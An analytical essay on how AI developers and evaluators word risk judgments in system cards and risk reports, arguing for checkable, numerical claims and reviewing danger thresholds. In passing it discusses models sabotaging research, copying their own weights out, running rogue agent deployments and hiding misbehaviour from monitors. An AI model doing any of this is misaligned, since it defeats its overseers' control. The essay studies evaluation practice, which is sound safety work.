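# Incentives to avoid falsifiable judgments in AI safety evaluation reports

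## What makes a judgment about AI risk checkable?

An evaluation report is a published account of tests on an AI model and what they imply about the model's risk. Developers usually publish one, called a system card or model card, when they release a model. Some also publish risk reports, which cover a company's models and safeguards together. Outside organizations also write evaluation reports, including METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

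Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the longer kind of report. It covers all the models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, including those only its staff use, as well as the company's security and monitoring. Anthropic's system cards mostly describe what one new model can do. The risk report is dated February, and a new one is due every three to six months.

Reviewers, journalists and officials all read these documents. METR's staff reviewed part of the February report with access to unpublished material, and METR (2026) found that the section on AI-automated research did not adequately support its rating of "very low" risk. Journalists read them for changes, as in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026)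 defines a frontier AI safety claim partly as one liable to inform public governance, standards or procurement.

A developer makes several inferences between testing a model and deciding to release it. Anthropic's tests showed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 knew a great deal of biology and chemistry. The company then described the filters and access controls meant to keep that knowledge from attackers, rated the remaining risk, and concluded that its development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Vishwarupe and colleagues call a bare benchmark score descriptive and a verdict that a model is safe enough normative. Whether a risk is worth taking is partly a question of values, and later events cannot settle it. How likely a harm is and whether a safeguard works are factual questions, but whether later evidence can support or contradict a developer's answers depends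 on how the developer words them.

### The four parts

A checkable claim is a judgment stated so that later evidence can count for or against it under a rule fixed beforehand. For example, using invented numbers, a report could give a 20% probability that, within 90 days of release, someone outside the company publishes a prompt that gets the model to answer at least half of a fixed set of 100 forbidden chemistry questions, as judged by a named laboratory. This claim has a defined event (the published prompt and the 50-question mark), a period (90 days), a probability (20%) and a resolution rule, which is the stated procedure for deciding whether the event happened (the laboratory's verdict). Some claims have a condition instead of a period, such as "if the company removes this filter". Others give a predicted range for a quantity.

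If any one part is missing, the author can avoid being shown wrong. Without the period, nobody knows whether a prompt found after two years counts. Without the definition, the company can call the answers harmless. Without the probability, the judgment is consistent with either outcome. Without the rule, people start arguing about how to decide the result after the event, when they already know which side they are on.

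Forecasting websites have long experience in making questions checkable. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* require question writers to define their terms, give dates, leave little room for discretion, and plan for the case where a data source disappears. Forecasters then supply the probabilities. Writers may not resolve their own questions, a rule that is also relevant to a company that grades its own forecasts. Metaculus also recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test, which a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. One of its examples of a question that has trouble passing is whether an AI will exhibit a goal its human creators did not supply, since it is unclear how to tell one type of goal from another. Metaculus suggests splitting a vague question into several specific ones. For example, "Will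 the US decline as a world power?" becomes separate questions about its GDP ranking, the dollar's reserve status and public debt, though each captures only part of what the asker wanted to know.

### Falsifiable and scorable

A claim is falsifiable if a single observation could contradict it. "This model cannot exploit this class of software flaw" is falsifiable, because one success refutes it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that failed attempts do not prove such a claim, because they may only mean that the testers used a poor method. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, an older model that exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common memory error) in one benchmark. After other researchers gave it new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, it exploited 71% on a single attempt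 and 100% with several. A rule-out claim, which states that test results show a model lacks a dangerous capability, is therefore risky to publish, and more informative because of that risk.

If an event given a 5% chance happens, the forecaster can fairly reply that 5% is not zero. In the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe a prediction market that gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare. When the court upheld the law, a prominent journalist declared the forecast wrong, although the market had left a 25% chance of that result. A single outcome is still some evidence when two forecasters disagree. If one said 5% and the other 50%, the event happening favours the second by ten to one and its not happening favours the first by 1.9 to one, but neither result proves either forecaster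 wrong.

Forecasts of this kind can be scored as their outcomes become known, giving the forecaster a track record that can be good or bad. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the usual measure. The Brier score of one forecast is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for several forecasts is the average of their individual scores, and lower is better. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

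Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 5%, and only the first happens. Counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.0025, and their average is about 0.044. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. If the 5% event had also happened, its squared gap would be 0.9025 and the forecaster's average would rise to 0.344, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

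Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 5%, about one in twenty happens. Calibration is only part of a good score. In the example, one event in three happened, so a forecaster who gave each event a probability of one in three would match the frequency exactly but still score 0.222, because those forecasts don't distinguish the event that happened from the two that did not.

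Calibration also takes many forecasts to measure. Suppose twenty independent events are each given a 5% probability. The chance that none happens is about 36% if 5% is right and about 12% if the true figure is 10%, so seeing none happen is only weak evidence for 5% over 10%. With 200 forecasts, the expected counts are 10 and 20, which are easier to distinguish. A company that issues a handful of risk ratings a year has far fewer forecasts than that to check.

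### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an analyst thinks an event is, and confidence is how sound the analyst thinks the basis for that judgment is. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, show that the two can vary independently. The chance that a card from a shuffled deck is black is one in two, and the chance that it is an ace is one in thirteen, but the basis for both estimates is equally sound. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning may have rigorously studied a close race or may know nothing about it.

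They further divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the responsiveness of the judgment to new information. For someone evaluating an AI model, these are how much the judgment rests on tests of that model rather than on general expectations, how far apart informed people's estimates could be, and how much another month of testing might change the estimate.

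The distinction can affect what a government does. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a site in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But his analysts could not find the programme's other parts, so he said he had low confidence in that judgment. Bush's policy required an imminent threat for a strike, so he declined to order one.

"We cannot rule out that the model would help an attacker" gives neither a likelihood nor a level of confidence. The sentence is consistent with a likelihood of 0.1% or 60%. Readers also cannot tell whether the writer ran weak tests, or strong tests with mixed results. Because a model's failure on a test does not prove that it lacks a capability, the sentence is true after almost any set of tests.

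Verbal ratings, which give a risk level in words such as "low" without a numerical range, can conflate likelihood with confidence. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document by the blogger thezvi (2026), says instead that Anthropic's specific claims supported "very low" but the company chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. A reader cannot tell from the rating alone whether Anthropic now considered harm more likely or its own evidence weaker.

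### Rewriting "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic used that phrase in February 2026 to rate the risk of catastrophic outcomes that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 substantially enable. The rating has no end date, probability or resolution rule. The event is also loosely defined, because Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and declines to adopt a statutory definition. The same phrase covers both the risk that Anthropic's systems add to everyone else's and the risk if the whole industry worked as Anthropic does.

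According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), "very low" meant that earlier models "do not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly" to later catastrophes. Anthropic used nearly the same wording for Opus 4.6. This official definition does not help much, because readers must still interpret "significant" and "significantly".

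The February report has better material further down. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a model's sabotage could create the conditions for a catastrophe, and expects most of the risk to pass through these or similar intermediate outcomes. Some of them are definable events. The table turns this material into three checkable claims. The numbers are illustrative and are not Anthropic's.

| Claim | Event or quantity | Period or condition | Probability or range | Resolution rule |
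|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Opus 4.6 copies its own weights to a computer outside Anthropic's control, with no human instruction | 12 months from publication | 0.01% to 0.5%; best estimate 0.1% | An outside reviewer with access to security logs publishes a yes or no |
| Tampering | Anthropic finds at least one case in which Opus 4.6 deliberately corrupted code or an experiment | 6 months from publication | 5% to 30%; best estimate 15% | Three outside reviewers, named in advance, vote on each suspected case |
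| Monitoring | Share of 200 sabotage attempts that Anthropic's monitoring catches | If an outside team instructs the model to make the attempts | 70% to 95% | The team publishes the count |

The escape claim can be checked against a clear event that is close to the original worry, but it leaves out the other seven pathways and whatever happens after an escape. It is also nearly useless for scoring forecasts in the short run. If no escape happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% gets 0.0001, a difference too small to reward anyone.

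The tampering claim concerns an event common enough that repeating the claim in every report would build a record. But it covers only the cases the company finds. Anthropic acknowledges that its automatic monitors do not cover every internal use of the model, and a developer that looked less hard would find fewer cases and seem safer. The claim also does not address whether an incident would lead to a catastrophe.

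The monitoring claim is the only one of the three that a single result can contradict, and the result could arrive within weeks. That result would also fill a gap, since Anthropic says it had not evaluated its automatic monitors end to end. It cannot show whether the model would ever attempt sabotage unprompted. Even together, the three claims do not establish an overall level of risk, so the developer might keep the verbal rating as a summary and explain how it derived the rating from the claims.

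### Vagueness, uncertainty, omission and secrecy

A judgment is vague when its wording leaves the reader unable to tell which outcomes or probabilities it covers. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". According to the Wall Street Journal article, they gave probabilities from 20% to 80% when asked what they meant.

An author can state exactly how uncertain they are. The tampering claim's range of 5% to 30% is wide, but evidence can still count against it. If a developer gives that range to 100 separate events and 60 of them happen, the range was wrong. A wide range is less informative than a narrow one, but it becomes uncheckable only as it approaches 0% to 100%, which excludes nothing. The table includes best estimates because the Brier formula needs a single number.

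Readers cannot check a claim that an evaluator leaves out of its report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is unusually open about such omissions. METR writes that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected these decisions. METR still gives its central finding in words rather than as a number. It concludes that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

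Secrecy can make even a definite claim impossible for outsiders to check. After three incidents involving its models, Anthropic assured a member of the US Congress that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this assurance while Anthropic withheld the logs. A resolution rule can address this problem if the judge is allowed to see evidence withheld from the public. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that confidential panels review such evidence at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. If even a panel is not allowed to see the evidence, they would bar authors from using it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold.

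## How do published AI evaluation reports state risk?

Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) criticizes reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in the first half of 2025. The companies gave test scores and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, but they usually didn't explain how the scores supported that conclusion or what scores would have changed it. Stein-Perlman objected to this more than to hedged wording. The table lists the six conclusions he examined, on biological weapons and cyberattacks.

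| Company and risk | Conclusion | Results in the report | What the company left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices | Its model o3 did well on one test and matched or beat experts on three others | How scores translate into help for a novice |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Gemini 2.5 Pro does not yet "consistently or completely" get a user through the key stages | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | Any comparison with humans; what would change its mind |
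| Anthropic, biology | Claude Sonnet 4 is below the level of concern | Many scores, often with a threshold for the single test | What most of the thresholds mean; which tests the conclusion depends on |
| OpenAI, cyber | Models do not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges | One model, Deep Research, solved 70% of them | What percentage would be sufficient |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | No dangerous capability | Low scores | Its thresholds |
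| Anthropic, cyber | No dangerous capability in Claude Opus 4 | "Generally higher performance" than an earlier model that had beaten two of three simulated networks | How many networks the new model beat |

The omissions matter most where the scores are high. Matching or beating human experts on three biology tests looks more like evidence of danger than of safety, and OpenAI did not explain why it concluded otherwise. Its cyber conclusion depends on the word "sufficiently", but it named no threshold, so it could have called 80% or 90% insufficient as well. Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to make its conclusion believable even without a threshold.

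Anthropic came closest to stating a rule, but Stein-Perlman thought at least two of its thresholds were absurd. He also found that Anthropic had changed a standard between reports. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that the biology benchmark LAB-Bench had become too easy to be a valid rule-out test. In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic placed its models below the threshold without mentioning this.

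One reader of the post defended the high thresholds, arguing that benchmarks overstate what a model can do in real work, which requires long memory and learning on the job. A model could therefore score like an expert and still be of little use to an attacker. That may be right, but then the company is relying on an argument about benchmarks rather than on the scores, and it should publish that argument. The same reader agreed that it was a problem that Anthropic had not explained its reasoning.

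### The STREAM checklist

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard that covers this missing step, among many other things. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test a model's chemical and biological abilities. Scores depend only on the reporting, so a company could run a poor test, describe it fully and still score well.

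The checklist has 28 items in six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model to perform at its best, the scores, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. Two items come close to calling for a checkable claim. One is whether the report states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The other is whether it gives conditions that would falsify its conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. Another item calls for predictions about how models will perform in the near future. If a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

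*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same generation of models that Stein-Perlman had criticised. For most tests, two analysts separately marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and recorded their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

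No single test came close to meeting every applicable item. The best-described test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 at least partially, and another test in the same report met 8 of 22. The best-described test in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The authors also pooled the reports, taking the best performance on each item from any of them, and found only 8 of 23 items fully satisfied and another 8 partially satisfied. The total may be 23 rather than 28 because some items are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. None of the three reports met the remaining seven items, which include the falsification conditions.

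Reed and colleagues add that OpenAI's safety policy describes "indicative thresholds", set in advance, that signal when a model may have become dangerous, and that Anthropic published thresholds for single tests. Both companies therefore had at least part of a rule, which makes this finding less damning. But OpenAI's report did not disclose its thresholds, and Anthropic's did not explain how results on several tests would combine into a verdict.

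Two of the study's examples show what a missing detail can hide. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed only that it was somewhat better than they were. When the study added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. In the o3 report, OpenAI used a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. The test's makers recommend a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer, and when they tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

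The sample is tiny and not random. The authors picked reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report of spring 2025 was probably worse. All three authors had also helped write STREAM, and they accept that others applying the same rubric could disagree with them. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over the years.

Statements from 2026 support that impression in part. By OpenAI's published description, a model reaches the Critical level of cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level, so it scaled up the testing of its safeguards. Stein-Perlman had complained of high scores being paired with an unexplained conclusion of safety. OpenAI instead treated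 doubt as a reason to act as if the danger might be real. Its wording still leaves room for dispute, because it attaches no number to "many" and its sentence about being unable to rule out the level gives no score that would have settled the question. Both studies' findings about Google DeepMind concern Gemini 2.5 Pro and do not show how the company reports on its current models.

### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

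Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports rate the risk itself as well as reporting test results. Anthropic's four ratings in February were "very low" for automated research, "very low but not negligible" for both sabotage by its models and help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for help with novel weapons.

The summary table gives no number or range for any of these ratings, and readers have to work out their order. "Very low but not negligible" presumably means a higher risk than "very low", in which case "very low" may include negligible risk. The fourth rating mixes likelihood with confidence. Directly below the table, Anthropic describes the risks in all four categories as "low", which is also the highest rating in the table.

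Anthropic gives priority to kinds of sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and a footnote gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. The footnote does not state the starting likelihood, so readers cannot calculate the added risk. A 50% increase would raise a 0.1% chance of catastrophe to 0.15%, but it would raise a 10% chance to 15%, which is a hundred times as much added risk.

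Ratings this close together are easy to mix up. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic corrected the system card for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the executive summary mistakenly gave the alignment risk as "low" while the body gave it as "very low". Someone who read only the summary could not have noticed the error, since the same evidence could have supported either rating. Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in its August risk report.

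Anthropic also revised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with such weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. This is a point in favour of verbal ratings, because Anthropic changed one in response to new evidence. But without numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the discovery raised Anthropic's risk estimate by a tenth or multiplied it by ten.

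Even careful readers disagree about what changed between Anthropic's February and August reports. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on what the document means for security professionals, reports that two of the four ratings rose and that automated research stayed at "low". But February's rating was "very low", so this rating seems to have risen as well. February's summary, where Anthropic used "low" for everything, may have misled the blogger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also gives the August rating as "low" and agrees with it, though METR thinks the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

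### Multiplying words

Anthropic showed more of its working in August than it had in February. It defined misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done what they can. As quoted by thezvi, it then divided the risk from the pathways it covers into three parts. The first comes from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about. The second comes from severe misalignment that nobody has noticed and that would show up across a broad range of situations, which Anthropic calls pervasive. The third comes from severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up only in narrow circumstances, which it calls context-dependent. Each part is a product of three factors:

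expected harm = P × H × U

P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Thezvi calls this an accounting identity. It holds whatever the values are, so the argument depends on the values, which Anthropic gives in words. Anthropic rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". It considers unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and its harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". For context-dependent misalignment, it rates the expected harm as "low" and mitigation as "likely". Together, these claims yield the "very low" rating that Anthropic then raised to "low" out of caution. Thezvi points out that this did not change the total, because Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its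 parts.

The August report also words its conclusion more strongly than the claims supporting it. According to its table of contents, it supports the claim that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four narrower claims. Anthropic judges it "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained the current models, and "unlikely" given its alignment tests. Together, these could justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them if they were independent, but they may not be. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if models turned out to be good at hiding misbehaviour from their overseers. If the report gave numerical probabilities, readers could check how much Anthropic had allowed for this overlap.

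Giving each of the two ratings for pervasive misalignment a plausible range shows how widely interpretations of the words can vary. These ranges are illustrative and are not Anthropic's.

| Factor | Anthropic's words | Illustrative range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, probability of occurrence | "very unlikely" | 0.1% to 5% | 50 |
| U, fraction of harm not prevented | "somewhat likely to be mitigated" | 20% to 50% | 2.5 |
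| P × U | | 0.02% to 2.5% | 125 |

The product ranges from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 40, a factor of 125. It does not yet include H, the harm itself. If estimates of H also differed by a factor of ten, the whole term would span a factor of 1,250.

Most of the spread comes from "very unlikely", whose range contributes a factor of 50, compared with 2.5 for the other phrase. That factor rises to 500 for a reader who thinks "very unlikely" can mean 1 in 10,000. Anthropic could therefore remove most of the ambiguity in this example by defining "very unlikely".

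Multiplying the extremes would overstate the uncertainty if the two factors were independent, because both are unlikely to be at the high end at once. But they are probably correlated, because a model that is good at hiding is more likely to be misaligned without anyone noticing, and the harm it does is also harder to prevent. Thezvi makes a similar objection to Anthropic's claim about mitigation, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to detect it and so has probably not mitigated it either.

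### Reports that give numbers

Other evaluation reports are far more exact. METR publishes a "time horizon" for many leading models. Its researchers measure how long skilled people take to finish a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

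The top of that interval is about eleven times the bottom, so METR was far from certain. But unlike the phrase "very low", the interval shows how uncertain METR was and lets another team check whether the estimate was too high or too low by running the model on similar tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its results in a similar way when it tested three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI staff built a company network called Zero Energy, had its security design reviewed, and deliberately planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every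 time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the quickest run as 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50.

Readers can calculate the statistical uncertainty from counts like these. If the 12 attempts were independent, 12 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the true success rate. Earlier in 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved an easier range in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 7% to 65%. That range was a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI also reported that the model completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, which shows that the failed runs often got far into the network.

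AISI has also published numerical estimates of trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons, measured as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat the projections again. A doubling time of 8 months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, while 4.7 months means about 5.9 times. Anyone who had planned around the first figure could see roughly how wrong it was and in which direction, whereas a statement that capabilities were "growing rapidly" would not have needed correcting.

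The institute was less exact about its own expectations for Zero Energy. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". That expectation cannot be scored because it has no date, although it was plainly too optimistic.

### Precise tests and loose conclusions

In all these examples, the statements about what happened in a test are more precise than those about what might happen in the world. Sometimes the same organisation makes both kinds of statement. In describing the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described the danger itself less precisely, saying that it could not rule out the Critical level.

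Part of the reason is that the second kind of statement is much harder to make. AISI tested the OpenAI models with their safeguards off and warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are on. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. To get from 12 successes out of 12 to the chance that a criminal uses the model to break into a real company this year, one would need to know three things the cyber range does not measure: how often criminals get past the safeguards, how many of them try, and how well real companies defend themselves.

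Readers can also infer too much from a precise figure. Suppose that each attempt to trick GPT-6 Astra is independent and has the average 8.5% chance of success. An attacker who tries 30 times then has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, five attempts would give the same chance. The newer model is harder to trick, but a refusal rate is of little use for judging risk without knowing how many attempts an attacker can make before the company shuts the account. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests are much easier to refuse than others, so the true chances could be higher or lower.

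Scores depend on choices that a reader may never see. Stein-Perlman found that Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, but got about 0.72 when it later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, although Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked such cases, so they don't show how often this happens, only that a score reported to two decimal places can misstate a model's ability by a factor of two or more.

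Some conclusions fall between a test score and a probability of harm. OpenAI's Critical level has a written definition that contains no probability, but outsiders can still use evidence to argue about whether a model has reached it. Advice also falls between the two. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. An organisation can follow that advice without knowing the odds of an attack, though it would need some idea of them to decide how much to spend.

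None of these documents shows why a company chose vague words for its conclusion. Anthropic's staff might have thought "very low" was a fair summary if they could not narrow their estimate of the risk in the worked example beyond the range 0.02% to 2.5%. They could also have used the same words if they had a narrower estimate but did not want outsiders to hold them to it.

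## Do labs keep to danger thresholds they set in advance?

A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set by a company in advance, that should trigger a response when a model reaches it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety policies with thresholds for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The companies usually write these as commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that".

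A danger threshold set in advance is the most checkable commitment a lab makes. The company sets it before seeing the results, so it cannot adjust the threshold to suit them. A rating such as "very low" comes at the end of testing, when the company already knows the scores and may have a release date in mind. A threshold also doesn't need a probability, since outsiders can look at whether the model reached it and whether the company responded.

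Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes an unusually exact threshold on CoBench, a test of whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Its best internal model, called Model 2, scored 62.8%. If a later model scores 90%, Anthropic will have to declare the threshold met or explain why its figure was wrong. Most thresholds are less exact, and even an exact one can stop constraining the lab.

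### How thresholds lose their force

Sometimes a threshold's wording can be read in two ways. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds. One threshold concerned AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That could mean doubling the rate at which models improve, or doubling the productivity of the people who improve them. After readers asked for clearer language, Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant the rate at which models improve, and changed the text.

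The two readings differ greatly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that researchers would have to work ten times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better algorithms. AI assistants mainly speed up the work on algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to speed up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to ten.

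The same model can also be run in reverse, from researchers' speed to the overall pace of progress. If researchers work twice as fast, algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast, and if algorithms account for half of all progress, the overall pace rises by only about 20%. A company in that position would have met the threshold if it refers to researchers' speed, but would be far below it if it refers to the overall pace.

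Tests can also saturate, meaning that models score so well that the scores no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones. Anthropic called the biology benchmark LAB-Bench too easy for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then used it again to place Claude 4 below the threshold. A stronger model should do even better on the same test, so if the Claude 4 models really fell short, either the test had not saturated or Anthropic had changed the threshold or the way it ran the test. Readers needed to know which explanation was right, especially for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the stricter protections it gave to the larger Claude Opus 4.

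Tests of AI research ability have had the same trouble. In *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, wunan passed on a complaint about a system card that described all its AI research tests as close to saturation. The median estimate from heavy users was that the model doubled their output, and the card offered little other evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration. One reasonable objection in the thread is that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But a company without hard enough tests or reliable surveys has little evidence that its model is still well below a threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote for METR in November that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

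Companies also revise their policies. Anthropic's has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes made it stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave the trust that helps oversee Anthropic the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. Others loosened it. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that the security standard in ASL-3, its stricter set of protections, had to guard against. It released its first model with those protections the same month.

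The largest revision changed what Anthropic promises to do when a model crosses a threshold. The old policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but crossing a threshold now obliges Anthropic to do less than before.

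### "Cannot rule out"

A company can also conclude that it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. How this affects the threshold depends on what the company does next.

In early 2025 the leading companies still said that their models were not capable enough in biology to be dangerous. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence of this. Google DeepMind reported soon afterwards that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level. All three companies now based their safety arguments on safeguards rather than on the limits of their models' abilities.

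The new position was easier to believe, given how well the models were scoring on biology tests. The thresholds also worked, in that doubt was enough to trigger the response. But the original question stayed open. None of the companies had to say how likely it was that its model could help a novice build a weapon, so no later finding could prove any of them wrong on that question. Only their claims about safeguards can now be proved wrong. Anthropic's claim did turn out to be partly wrong, when the company discovered that its classifiers had not been running on contractors' conversations.

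Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. Its policy then had a threshold called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to publish an account of the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own and what it had done to address that risk. Anthropic published this account for Claude Opus 4.6 even though it said the model had not crossed the threshold. It also said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

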